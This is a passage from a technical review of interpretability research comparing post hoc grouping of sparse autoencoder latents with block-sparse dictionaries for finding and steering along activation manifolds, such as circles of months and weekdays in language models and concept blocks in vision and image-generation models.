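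For a broader test, Fel and colleagues trained new linear probes on all of a dictionary's codes at once. These probes did better than probes on raw activations for classification and came close to them for segmentation and depth. The codes are computed from the activations, so they can't contain any information that the activations lack. They probably did better on classification because selecting blocks and taking each coordinate's largest value across the image makes class information easier for a linear probe to read. Segmentation and depth need a prediction for each patch, so fine detail that the dictionary discards probably matters more for those tasks.

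Fel and colleagues also rendered twelve 3D models under a moving sun and ranked blocks by how closely their contributions followed the lighting. The norm of one block tracked the scene's brightness, and another block tracked the amount of cast shadow, whatever the object was. But a norm is a single number, so a single SAE latent could track brightness too. The renders also show only that the blocks correlate with lighting, not that DINOv3 uses them.

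### What each intervention tests

Causal evidence requires changing the activations and observing the output. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments of this kind. Like most such work, it intervenes on a shape that researchers found with labels, rather than on a group of SAE latents or a block.

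| Experiment | Model | Where the shape or subspace came from | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues, main test | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Circular probe on PCA components | The shape |
| Engels and colleagues, second test | Mistral 7B | Plane of an SAE cluster | The group |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | PCA of labelled prompts | The shape |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Curve through labelled averages | The shape |
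| Dalili and Mahdavi, month and weekday blocks | Mistral 7B | SASA blocks | The block |
| Fel and colleagues | Stable Diffusion XL | Blocks | The block |

### Interventions on the calendar circles

In their main experiments, Engels and colleagues found the circles of weekdays and months by running PCA on activations from the test questions, keeping the first five components, and using the known day or month to fit a linear probe from those components to a position on a circle. They then overwrote this position. Because the circles did not come from their SAE clusters, the results support the circular shape but not the clustering.

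They also moved the point to other angles and distances from the centre. Mistral 7B's answers to weekday questions followed the angle, as expected if the model uses the point's position on the circle to determine the day.

In a second test, which did use the clusters, Engels and colleagues projected Mistral 7B's layer 8 activations onto the plane of the weekday cluster and fitted the circular probe inside that plane. They measured success as the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the answer that matched the new day, so a more negative number means a stronger effect.

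| Probe fitted at layer 8 | Used at layer 8 | Used at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle from PCA components | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| Circle in the SAE cluster's plane | −2.01 | −2.32 |

At layer 8, the cluster's plane was somewhat less effective than the ordinary probe. At layer 6, the ordinary probe stopped working, while the cluster's plane worked better than it had at layer 8. This may be because the ordinary probe relied on details of a small set of similar prompts at one layer, whereas the SAE learned its directions from much more varied text.

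This is the best causal evidence for a post hoc group, though it covers only weekdays in one model. The cluster supplied the right plane but not each day's position in it, so the researchers needed labels to fit the circle.

### Steering along curves in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama without SAE latents. They sorted prompts into bins by temperature, age, year, colour or day, and averaged the activations in each bin after PCA. They then moved the activation of a base prompt in small steps from one average to the next. As they moved along the temperature curve, the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning" changed smoothly and in a sensible order.

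The order is more informative than the smoothness, because a network's output is a continuous function of its activations. Small enough steps between any two states, even unrelated ones, change the probabilities smoothly.

Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages, which they call the activation manifold. They fitted a second curve, the behaviour manifold, to the model's output probabilities. Then they compared steering from one answer to another along the activation manifold with steering in a straight line.

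On the straight path, probability often jumped to a distant answer without passing through the ones in between, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. This may happen because a straight path can pass near the centre of the circle, where most of the weekday signal is lost. If the seven days are evenly spaced, Monday and Thursday are about 154 degrees apart, and the midpoint of the line between them is only 22 percent as far from the centre as the days are.

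To measure how unnatural the outputs became, Wurgaft and colleagues added up their distance from the behaviour manifold along the whole path:

$$E = \int_0^1 \min_{q \in \mathcal{M}_y} \Big( -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i(t)\, q_i} \Big)\, dt$$

Here $p_i(t)$ is the probability of answer $i$ at point $t$ on the path, and $q$ is a set of probabilities on the behaviour manifold $\mathcal{M}_y$. The distance is zero when $p$ and $q$ are the same.

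They also ran the test in reverse. They searched for activations that would produce the outputs along a path on the behaviour manifold, then measured how closely the resulting path followed the activation manifold.

| Task | Unnaturalness, straight path | Unnaturalness, curved path | Match with activation manifold, straight path ($R^2$) | Match, path found from outputs ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
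| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The curved path did about 2.8 times better on average, but some of this advantage comes from how the path is constructed. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so we would expect these days to become likely on the way. Comparing it with a path of short straight lines through the same averages would show whether the curvature between them matters.

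The reverse test is better evidence because the search targeted only the outputs and still found paths that curved like the activation manifold, although it was confined to 32 PCA components of the space in which the researchers had fitted the curve. The match was much weaker for ages than for the other tasks. The weekday result is also compatible with Gupta and colleagues' finding that weekdays are separate states, because both weekday curves interpolate between seven averages.

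The method also worked on a two-dimensional surface. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the cells of a five-by-five grid and gave Llama the words visited on long random walks between neighbouring cells. Steering along one coordinate of the surface moved the predicted position up or down the grid with little sideways movement.

All of this requires labels and a known order of values. Wurgaft and colleagues list the lack of an unsupervised way to fit the manifold as a limitation. A good group of latents or a good block could supply the points for an unsupervised fit, but they tested neither.

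### Steering images with blocks

Fel and colleagues made the clearest attempt to vary the values within a block, using Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which generates images from text. They trained a Grassmannian block-sparse featurizer on SDXL and picked out blocks for recognisable concepts. They then prompted SDXL for a pretzel and, during four steps of image generation, held the pretzel block at values it takes on real activations. Different values produced pretzels with different twists and braids.

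For other concepts, including hats and coffee, Fel and colleagues used a Kohonen map to fit a two-dimensional grid to the points inside a block. The method bends the grid to follow the cloud of points. They then generated an image at each grid position. In their blog post, they describe smooth changes in the brim and crown of the hats and in the milk pattern of the coffee.

These interventions test the block itself and concern variation within a concept, whereas the month and weekday steering by Dalili and Mahdavi mostly tested whether a block controls the presence of a concept. The SDXL evidence is weaker in other ways. It consists of example images without scores, and Fel and colleagues do not measure their claim that moving through the dense regions of a block keeps the images realistic. They also report no comparison with grouped SAE latents or with a random subspace of the same size.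 The pretzel block has 16 directions, and the prompt already asks for a pretzel, so changing 16 random directions might also produce varied pretzels.

### Moving one latent, a group or a block

Bhalla and colleagues argue that steering with a single latent can push an activation off the manifold. A stronger push makes this worse. Suppose the months lie on a unit circle and an SAE has one latent for each month. Moving an activation from March to within 10 degrees of June takes about 5.7 units of the June direction, which leaves it almost 5.8 times as far from the centre as any real month. September is opposite March, so adding one unit of its direction moves the activation to the centre, where it no longer represents any month.

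A group of latents allows a cleaner intervention, which removes the old value before adding the new one:

$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in G} z_i d_i + m'$$

Here $G$ is the group, the sum is its current contribution, and $m'$ is the contribution that replaces it, such as the group's average contribution on June tokens. The rest of the activation stays the same, including the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The formula for a block is the same, except that the block's contribution $D_g z_g$ replaces the sum.

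Neither method guarantees that $m'$ is on the manifold. Halfway along the straight line between two neighbouring months, the activation is only 3 percent too close to the centre, but halfway between two opposite months it is at the centre. Moving smoothly along the manifold still requires fitting the curve inside the subspace, as Fel and colleagues did with their grid.

The group or block also has to be complete. If a group lacks latents that supply a fifth of March's contribution, that fifth remains after the change, and the activation ends up 11 degrees short of June. Splitting a shape across two blocks causes the same problem if a researcher changes only one of them. A group or block that contains too much is also risky. For example, editing the GPT-2 block that responds to weekdays, months, years and seasons could change the year when a researcher meant to change only the month.

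### Agreement between SAEs

If groups of latents correspond to something in the network, different SAEs should agree on what the groups represent even when their individual latents differ. Bhalla and colleagues found this pattern when they compared their Llama SAEs on inputs from one manifold, and this is some evidence for grouping.

Some agreement is expected, since any two accurate SAEs must preserve position on the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues also chose the inputs using labels. Their result suggests that each SAE contains a shared shape, but not that an unsupervised method would find it in each one. Running the Ising procedure on several SAEs and comparing the groups would test this directly.

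In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, identical except for their random initialisation. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. About 52 percent of latents reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent of them. Longer training did not remove these unstable latents, which still made up about 8 percent of all latents after 10 billion tokens.

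The directions of the unstable latents were concentrated in a smaller part of activation space that was much the same in every SAE, so these latents were not random. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect on synthetic data with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. The SAEs reliably found the 80, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. So different SAEs can find related subspaces but divide them up differently.

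However, this is weak evidence about individual manifolds. The unstable directions had an effective dimension of about 60 percent of the whole space, far more than any circle or helix would occupy. The matching rule would also miss the simplest kind of disagreement, where two SAEs tile the same circle with latents at different angles. If each SAE uses four evenly spaced latents, every latent is within 45 degrees of one in the other SAE, so the rule counts all of them as reappearing.

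The unstable latents also had less effect on the model's next-token predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four of them for every stable latent to allow for the unstable latents' lower firing rates. Many unstable latents responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, which manifold researchers don't usually study. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that shared subspaces may not explain every unstable latent.

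Blocks may also depend on the starting point of training. In Jerpelea and Ananthram's synthetic experiments, one training run could place a shape in a single block while another split the same shape across two. There appears to be no published test of whether block dictionaries trained from different starting points on a real model represent a manifold consistently.

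## The shapes each approach assumes

A dictionary made of low-dimensional blocks returns low-dimensional blocks whatever the activations look like. The block design fixes several properties of the result before training starts, but not the curve inside a block. Grouping an SAE's latents also relies on assumptions, but they are harder to see because they are built into the SAE, the measure of co-activation and the clustering algorithm.

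### What a block fixes in advance

A block design assumes that each concept lies in a flat subspace with no more dimensions than the block has directions, that concepts combine by addition, and that each concept belongs in one block.

Fel and colleagues acknowledge that flatness is a stronger assumption than low intrinsic dimension, since a one-dimensional curve can bend through many dimensions. They still expect trained networks to satisfy it, because concepts that are active together interfere if their subspaces overlap, and small subspaces make overlap easier to avoid. This argument gives only a loose limit on subspace size, since 64 concepts active together in DINOv3's 768 dimensions could each have 12 dimensions without any overlap.

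The theory behind SASA also requires subspaces to be nearly perpendicular. Dalili and Mahdavi assume that with $s$ active features, any direction in one feature's subspace has a cosine below $1/(2s-1)$ with any direction in another's. For the 20 active blocks they used on GPT-2, the limit is about 0.026. If GPT-2 had 4,096 six-dimensional features, one for every block in the dictionary, its 768 dimensions would be too few to meet this limit, because some pair of directions from different subspaces would have a cosine of at least 0.035. The condition guarantees recovery in the worst case, so SASA can work without it, but the guarantee probably doesn't cover the dictionaries that people train.

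These assumptions don't determine how the points inside a block are arranged. A block of two directions can hold a circle, a filled disc, a straight line, seven separate clusters or a cross. The loss depends on the reconstruction error and, in some designs, on the size of the block's code or the strength of its directions, but not on the angle of a point within the block, so if the twelve months appear in calendar order around a ring, that order came from the activations.

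The ring's empty centre is weaker evidence, because the selection rule can produce a hole. The vanilla and Grassmannian designs keep only the blocks with the largest norms, which removes points near the origin. Suppose the activations in a block's plane form a round Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and the block fires only when its norm exceeds 2. About 14 percent of the points survive, and 92 percent of those lie between radius 2 and 3, so they would look like a ring. The group lasso design subtracts its threshold from the norm, so with a threshold of 2 it would move most of these points to within 1 of the centre. Comparing the designs on the same concept would therefore show whether a hole is real.

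Some methods do fix the shape. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses data to a few coordinates and rebuilds the data from them, while keeping the coordinates close to a distribution that the designer picks. The usual choice is Gaussian, which makes the space of coordinates flat. *Constructing VAE Latent Spaces with Prescribed Topology* (van Hulst, Heemels and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets the designer pick a space such as a torus instead. This suits data whose shape is known, such as the angles in a protein's backbone or in a robot's joints. But a VAE with a circular space would give every month an angle even if the months lay on a straight line in the activations, so finding a circle there would not show that the activations are circular.

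Researchers can also impose a shape when they interpret a block's codes. A Kohonen map always returns a grid, and a probe trained to map months to their calendar positions will produce some sort of ring from six-dimensional codes even if the codes are random. PCA is safer because it uses no labels and has no target shape.

### Blocks of the wrong size

A block that is too small has the same problem as an SAE latent. Suppose a dictionary reconstructs a hollow sphere of radius 1 using blocks of two directions, with one active block per point. Each block spans a plane through the centre, and exactly a tenth of the sphere's surface lies within 0.1 of that plane. The dictionary therefore needs at least ten blocks to keep the error below 0.1 at every point, and 16 blocks whose planes share an axis would be enough. A single block of three directions would reconstruct the sphere perfectly.

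A small block can also misrepresent the shape. A helix looks like a circle when viewed along its axis. If years lie on a helix and a two-direction block captures only the circle, two years one full turn apart would land on the same point, and a researcher might conclude that the model treats them alike.

A block that is too large has room for unrelated features. Fel and colleagues count a block once however many of its directions are in use, so training encourages using the spare ones. This effect is strongest for features that occur together, because putting them in one block leaves room to use another block for something else. If "December" and "Christmas" were two separate one-dimensional features, a single block could hold both and show a two-dimensional patch of points. The objection that the method imposes structure is strong in such cases. The separability index and the ε-mixture index,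 which Engels and colleagues developed for clusters of latents, could flag some of these mergers if applied inside a block.

A manifold may also be split across several blocks even when one would be big enough. SASA split Mistral 7B's months across several blocks, although each block had more directions than a ring should need. One possible reason is that concepts overlap. Months and weekdays could share a general "calendar" direction, but a block design cannot share a direction between blocks. It must learn the direction twice, put months and weekdays in the same block, or give the direction its own block. Statisticians have versions of structured sparsity that use overlapping groups or trees, and Fel and colleagues say that the unit should change where the geometry is hierarchical or overlapping.

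### Description length

Since reconstruction error falls as blocks grow, it can't tell a designer how large they should be. Fel and colleagues instead count the bits needed to transmit an activation at a fixed level of error:

$$L = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_{\text{code}} + L_{\text{residual}} + L_{\text{dictionary}}$$

The first term, the support term, counts the bits needed to identify the $k$ active blocks out of $G$. The code term counts the bits for the coordinates inside those blocks, and the residual term counts the bits for what the blocks leave unexplained. The last term is the number of bits needed to describe the dictionary, divided by the number of tokens it is used to encode. A coordinate with variance $\sigma^2$ takes about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\sigma^2/\delta)$ bits, where $\delta$ is the tolerated error, so a coordinate whose variance is 15 times the tolerated error takes about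 two bits.

Blocks are much cheaper to name than separate latents. Naming 16 active blocks out of 4,096 takes

$$\log_2\binom{4096}{16} \approx 148 \text{ bits.}$$

If each block has three directions, an SAE with the same number of directions has 12,288 latents, 48 of them active, and naming those takes

$$\log_2\binom{12288}{48} \approx 449 \text{ bits.}$$

This saving of about 300 bits assumes that every concept needs three directions. If the 16 concepts on a token need only one latent each, specifying them among 12,288 takes about 173 bits, and the SAE can distinguish three times as many concepts. The 449-bit figure also assumes that every set of 48 latents is equally likely. If the latents always fired in the same groups of three, anyone who knew the groups could specify the active ones in 148 bits too. Post hoc grouping could therefore recover much of the saving, and description length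 would be a natural way to score the grouping.

The published curves instead fix the number of blocks and the number of active blocks, and vary only the number of directions per block. The SAE at one end of a curve thus has 4,096 latents with 16 active, and specifying which are active takes 148 bits, the same as for the blocks. Larger blocks therefore do better on these curves only because they leave less unexplained. Part of their advantage may come from having more active coordinates. A fairer test would compare the best SAE of any width and sparsity with the best block dictionary.

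With that qualification, blocks gave shorter descriptions of DINOv3's activations than single directions did. Fel and colleagues read their main result at an error of 20 percent of the variance and found the same preference at 1, 5 and 10 percent. The best block size depended on the design:

| Design | Block size with the shortest description | Effective rank of 16-direction blocks |
|---|---|---|
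| Grassmannian | 2 to 4 | About 10 |
| Vanilla | 1 to 3 | About 10 |
| Group lasso | Tolerates the largest blocks, but leaves more unexplained | About 3 |

A block size of 1 is an SAE with signed levels, so the vanilla design did not always gain from blocks. The best size also fell as the dictionary got wider, presumably because a wide dictionary can cover one concept with several small blocks. The minima are shallow and the grid of sizes is coarse. Fel and colleagues trust only the general direction of the effect. The result therefore favours small blocks over single directions and large blocks, but does not show that three is the best size.

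The description-length criterion also favors merging two features that usually occur together, whether or not the model treats them as one, because going from 16 to 15 active blocks saves about 8 bits.

### How many dimensions a block uses

The other check is to give blocks more directions than they should need and measure how many they use. The stable rank of a block's code is its total variance divided by the variance along its strongest direction. It is 1 if the block uses one direction and 16 if it uses 16 equally. On DINOv3, the average stable rank stayed between 2 and 4 even when blocks had 16 directions. Fel and colleagues conclude that the model's concepts are roughly three-dimensional on average.

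The number depends heavily on the measure. Effective rank, which gives more weight to weak directions, did not level off in the same way. It reached about 10 for blocks of 16 directions in the vanilla and Grassmannian designs, as the table shows. Because dictionary size was limited, only four of the 96 configurations of each design had blocks that large.

In InceptionV1's curve block, the first harmonic contains 59 percent of the variance. If that harmonic traces a circle, its two directions have 29.5 percent each, and the stable rank is about $100/29.5 = 3.4$. But the effective rank is nearly 7, so a block size of three, based on the stable rank, would be too small for this curve.

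A block with a stable rank of 3 may contain a three-dimensional concept, or it may have merged three unrelated one-dimensional features. An average stable rank of 3 could also come from a mix of one-dimensional and five-dimensional concepts. To see how much of the rank comes from merging, researchers could train the same designs on synthetic data with only one-dimensional features and measure the stable rank there.

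### What grouping assumes

Grouping has the advantage of not fixing a concept's dimension in advance, but it inherits the SAE's bias towards single directions. Bhalla and colleagues found that TopK and L1 SAEs divide the space around the weekdays differently, so the pieces that a grouping method has to reassemble depend on the SAE's design as well as on the model.

The Ising method then reduces each latent's level to on or off. This loses the most information when the SAE represents manifolds compactly. For example, suppose an SAE represents dates such as "14 March" with a few latents for the day of the month and a few for the month, all on at every date and off elsewhere. Their on-off states are identical, so no measure based on those states can separate the day latents from the month latents, but the activation levels would, because the day and month vary independently.

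The Ising model also contains only pairwise interactions. Suppose latents $a$ and $b$ each fire half the time, independently, and $c$ fires if and only if exactly one of them does. Any two of the three are independent, so every coupling is zero, although any two determine the third. Rarely active latents can't reproduce this extreme case, and leaving out higher-order interactions may lose little in practice. Bhalla and colleagues cite work on nerve cells in which pairwise interactions explained the vast majority of the correlations among many cells. Whether the same is true of SAE latents has to be tested.

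Several thresholds also affect the result. A latent counts as on at any activation above zero, so an activation of 0.01 has the same effect as an activation of 5. Another setting determines which couplings are kept, and a researcher must decide how sharp a drop in variance indicates a low-dimensional shape. Varying these choices takes little compute because the SAE stays the same. Groups that persist across many settings are more trustworthy than groups that appear at only one.

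Block dictionaries assign each direction to a single block, just as Louvain assigns each latent to a single group. This limit is easier to remove when grouping latents afterwards, because a researcher can replace Louvain with a clustering method that allows overlapping groups, without retraining anything.

Conditioning on other latents removes only indirect dependence. If "December" and "Christmas" are directly dependent, their coupling stays positive, and a method that relies on co-activation may group them. Both approaches can therefore mistake correlated features for one multidimensional feature.

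### Could the months be twelve separate features?

*Negative Results on Group SAEs* objects that a set of related latents may only be several one-dimensional features that tend to occur together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) provide the best support for this objection in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, where they produced a circle of months from twelve separate features.

They split Wikipedia text into chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk. A small network then compressed these 10,000 yes-or-no entries into fewer numbers and reconstructed them:

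$$\hat{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b)$$

Here $f$ lists the words present, and each column of $W$ is the direction of one word, so every month is a one-dimensional feature by construction. Yet when the network compressed the entries to 1,000 numbers, PCA on the twelve month directions showed a circle. PCA on the month entries in the data before compression also showed a circle, because months co-occur in text in a cyclic pattern.

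This arrangement can improve reconstruction because related words overlap. When "December" appears in a chunk, it raises the reconstructed value for "Christmas", which is often correct. If all twelve months appear, their effects on "Christmas" cancel. The arrangement also needs smaller weights. Projecting 10,000 features onto 1,000 shared dimensions requires squared weights that add up to about 1,000, compared with about 10,000 for keeping the features apart and filtering out their interference. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, therefore favours this arrangement.

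Whether the features form a circle depends on how many dimensions the network has. In a smaller experiment with twelve cyclically correlated features, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve it made them all perpendicular.

This account fits an observation from Mistral 7B, where "winter" appeared between December and January on the circle of months. An important difference between the two settings is that a chunk of 20 paragraphs can mention several months, while a month token names only one. Prieto and colleagues also distinguish presence-coding features from value-coding ones, and use the distinction to explain structured representations that arise without correlations. A count or a temperature is naturally a value, so twelve yes-or-no features model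 it poorly. Shi and colleagues describe a counting task in which a language model manipulates a curved manifold that dictionary latents cut into discrete pieces.

### What the available tests can show

Irreducibility tests do not resolve the objection, because twelve separate directions spread evenly around a plane also pass them. Any band that the ε-mixture index uses could hold at most three of the twelve months, and the separability index would be high, as it is for any circle. The tests would therefore count twelve separate features as one irreducible feature. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are purely statistical and that the degree of reducibility given by the relaxed scores may be subjective.

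A matched null can rule out only the alternative it represents. The Fourier null test on InceptionV1 used random noise, so it rules out only noise. A null for this objection would contain separate one-dimensional features with the same correlations as the real concept, and the data of Prieto and colleagues could serve as one. If a score is equally high on their months and on a language model's months, it is not evidence of a single feature.

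Interventions show more because they test whether the model uses the plane. When Engels and colleagues moved a point around the weekday circle, Mistral's answer followed the angle. This would also happen if the model used seven separate weekday directions in the same plane. As the point turns from Monday towards Tuesday, its component along Monday falls and its component along Tuesday rises, so the answer should change halfway. The points between days help distinguish a continuous circle from separate directions. At these points, Gupta and colleagues found that later layers reacted as if the days were separate states. The same test on temperature, age or curve orientation would show whether the model treats those as continuous.

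For a concept with a few fixed values, it matters little whether the values are described as separate latents or as points along a continuous variable. Telling twelve equally likely months apart takes $\log_2 12 \approx 3.6$ bits, whether each month is identified by its own latent or by an angle. Both descriptions also use the same plane, so a group or a block that finds this plane is useful either way. The distinction matters more when a researcher wants to claim that the model has a continuous variable, or to steer to values between the known ones.

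### More manifolds than concepts

Engels also worries that a network may contain many more manifolds than concepts. His example is the embedding layer, which assigns each token a fixed vector. "April", "May" and "June" are both months and first names, and "March" and "May" are also verbs, so each of these tokens could lie on several curves.

Low-dimensional structure is easy to find in small sets of points. Any three embeddings lie in a plane, and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens contains about 21 trillion sets of three. Almost none of these planes are meaningful, so a method needs a way to choose among them.

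Both approaches mostly avoid the problem of shared vectors by assuming that features don't overlap. The multidimensional version of the superposition hypothesis requires different features to occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, so two curves that share the vector for "April" can't count as separate features. Hard membership, which assigns each latent or direction to a single group, has a similar effect in practice, because a latent assigned to the months can't also be used for first names. The resulting dictionary shows the researcher only one of the possible ways to divide the space.

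Minimizing description length doesn't help find manifolds in the embedding layer. A dictionary with one latent for each of the 50,257 tokens reconstructs every embedding exactly, and specifying the right latent takes less than 16 bits. The number of bits needed to describe the dictionary, averaged over the tokens in the text, also falls towards zero as the amount of text grows. With enough text, the shortest description would be a list of tokens that contains no manifolds.

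A causal criterion is more promising, because it counts only the shapes that later layers use. But an intervention needs a candidate shape to test, and nobody can test trillions of them. *Negative Results on Group SAEs* suggests that the search may need to start from circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a computation. A researcher would then look for shapes in the activations that a circuit reads, for example when it adds four months to January. This would narrow the search considerably, but only for computations that somebody has already identified.

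## Compute, data and reuse

Both approaches start from a dictionary trained on hundreds of millions of activations, and producing those activations can take much longer than training the dictionary. Dalili and Mahdavi timed the two steps on Mistral 7B. Running the model on a million tokens took about 25 times as long as SASA's forward and backward passes on the resulting activations. (They ran the whole model but used activations from layer 8 of 32, so stopping there would reduce the ratio to about six.)

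An SAE needs much the same matrix multiplications as a block dictionary with the same number of directions, so a team starting from scratch uses about as much compute to train either one. Grouping latents afterwards saves compute only if a suitable SAE already exists.

### Reusing a released SAE

Engels and colleagues found their GPT-2 circles in SAEs that someone else had trained, and SAEs for much larger models are now public. These include the Gemma Scope collection and the SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B described in Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Downloaded weights are a safer basis for research than a hosted service. Goodfire released an online demo and an API with *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* but had deprecated both by February 2026.

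Grouping latents by firing patterns still requires running the model and the SAE on text, though usually on far less text than training takes. The SAE that Bhalla and colleagues searched has 32,768 latents, with 64 active per token. In an SAE like this, a million tokens is plenty to detect two latents with average firing rates that each fire on half of the tokens where the other does. They would fire together about 1,000 times, compared with about four times by chance.

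Detecting mutual exclusion takes more data. With 537 million pairs to check, many independent pairs will never fire together just by luck, unless the text is long enough for each pair to be expected to fire together about 20 times. By this rough calculation, average latents need about five million tokens. Latents that fire a tenth as often need over 500 million, as much text as Bhalla and colleagues used to train their SAEs. Reuse therefore saves the most for common concepts and for latents that overlap.

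Collecting the firing patterns on 5 million tokens would take about 1 percent of the compute needed to train a new dictionary on 500 million. On Llama 3.3 70B, collecting them might take a few GPU-hours, compared with a few hundred for training.

The firing patterns are also small enough to store. The indices and activation values of 64 active latents fit in 256 bytes per token, while a full Llama-3.1-8B activation takes 8,192 bytes at 16-bit precision. A researcher can save the patterns once and try new thresholds, similarity measures and clustering algorithms without running the model again.

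However, a released SAE has a fixed layer, width and number of active latents, and on synthetic data grouping worked well only within a certain range of sparsity. Bhalla and colleagues trained 25 SAEs of their own on a single layer, and 16 passed their reconstruction threshold. Grouping does not always need this many, since they were comparing designs. But if a released SAE tiles a concept badly, the only remedy is to train another.

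### The cost of comparing every pair

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of latents, so the Llama SAE, with 64 times as many latents as the SAEs in the synthetic test, had about 4,100 times as many pairs. The compute required depends on the measure. The table assumes 32,768 latents with 64 active per token.

| Measure | Main computation | Passes over the firing patterns |
|---|---|---|
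| Cosine similarity of decoder directions | One product of the decoder matrix with itself | None |
| Conditional co-activation, Jaccard similarity, PMI or phi | Counting 2,016 pairs per token | One |
| Partial correlation | Inverting one matrix with 32,768 rows | One |
| Ising couplings | Fitting 537 million numbers | Many |

The measures in the second row all use the same counts, so a researcher who has the counts can switch between these measures with little extra computation. A million tokens require about two billion additions to the table of counts, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes.

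Bhalla and colleagues do not report how they made the Ising fit feasible on Llama. They describe the fitting procedure only for the synthetic test. For Llama, they do not give the running time, hardware or number of tokens, or say whether they left out any latents or pairs.

The fit is probably feasible with some care. A naive implementation uses about two billion multiplications per token each time it evaluates the pseudo-likelihood and its gradient, roughly a quarter of what Llama-3.1-8B uses to process the token. The optimiser may need hundreds of evaluations, and choosing the regularisation strength requires a separate fit for each candidate value.

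Because almost every latent is off on any given token, a program can compute the result for "all latents off" once and then, for each token, correct it for the 64 that are on. This reduces the work per token about 500-fold.

Memory could then become the bottleneck. In the synthetic test, Bhalla and colleagues used L-BFGS, an optimiser that stores a history of its recent steps. For the full coupling matrix at 32-bit precision, a ten-step history alone would take about 86 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes of the A100 GPUs that Dalili and Mahdavi used. Fitting one latent at a time avoids this problem. Keeping only the 8,192 most common latents would also cut the number of pairs to a sixteenth, but exclude rare concepts from the search.

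Conditional co-activation separated the nine test latents about as well as the Ising fit, so the Ising fit is hard to justify as a first step on current evidence. It would be sensible to count joint firings first, then fit couplings only among latents whose grouping is still ambiguous. For latents that never fire together, the counts have to come from enough text, as calculated above.

### Training runs for block dictionaries

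A block dictionary has no pairwise stage, but its designer has to choose the block size before training. Fel and colleagues trained each of their three designs on DINOv3 with 96 combinations of block size, number of blocks and number of active blocks. That made 288 runs, each with three passes through the data, for one layer of one model. Of the 96 combinations, 16 had one direction per block, so varying the block size made the sweep six times as large.

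Most users would not need such a sweep. Fel and colleagues ran theirs to measure how block size affects the result. A team that trusts their answer of two to four directions for DINOv3 could train just two or three dictionaries. No comparable sweep exists for language models, where Dalili and Mahdavi used blocks of six on GPT-2 and eight on Mistral.

Training extra dictionaries also adds little compute if the team stores the activations. On Mistral, collecting the activations was measured to take 25 times as much compute as training one dictionary. If training one dictionary takes 1 unit, the total is 26 units for one dictionary and 34 for nine with different block sizes, since they can all use the same activations. Storing 500 million activations at 16-bit precision takes about 4.1 terabytes. Each additional layer needs its own dictionary and storage, but a single run of the whole model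 can supply the activations for all layers. SAEs also need a separate dictionary for each layer, so a public collection of SAEs that covers many layers saves a lot of work.

The constraints on blocks add little computation to a training run. The Grassmannian design makes the directions in each block perpendicular again only every 20 steps. With blocks of three directions and Fel and colleagues' batch size of 8,192, this correction adds less than 0.01 percent to the number of arithmetic operations. It may take a larger share of the running time, because GPUs handle many small factorisations less efficiently than one large multiplication.

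Computing SASA's nuclear norm penalty requires the singular values of every block, which Dalili and Mahdavi compute for all blocks in one batch. They also note that the nuclear norm of a block equals the smallest weight decay penalty that any encoder and decoder with the same product can have. Ordinary weight decay could therefore shrink unneeded directions with almost no extra computation. Its effect would be slightly different in SASA as they trained it, because they fixed the length of every decoder direction at one.

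After training, a block dictionary computes a concept's position on its manifold in one forward pass. For the Mistral dictionary, this takes about 134 million multiplications, or 2 percent of the multiplications the model performs per token.

Needing only one pass is an advantage over methods that solve an optimisation problem for every activation, but not much of one over a grouped SAE, which also needs only one pass once the groups are known. The grouping has to be computed only once.

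### How much data a subspace needs

Dalili and Mahdavi also argue that splitting a feature across many latents increases the amount of training data needed. They compare two numbers of samples. One is the number needed for every direction in a fragmented dictionary to receive at least one example. Suppose the dictionary has $N$ fixed directions, and each sample goes to the direction that fits it best. For every direction to receive a sample with probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of samples $n$ must satisfy

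$$n \ge (N-1)\log\left(\frac{N(1-\delta)}{\delta}\right)$$

This is a version of the coupon collector's problem, in which the last few coupons take the longest to find. For the 16 signed directions that cover a circle to within 0.1 of its radius, $\delta = 0.05$ requires at least 86 samples.

The other number is for estimating the feature's subspace with PCA. If the feature has embedding dimension $d$, its points lie at distance $t$ from the origin and activations have $a$ entries, then

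$$n \ge 128\, d^2 \log\left(\frac{2a}{\delta}\right)\frac{t^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples are enough to place every point of the feature within $\varepsilon$ of the estimated subspace, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

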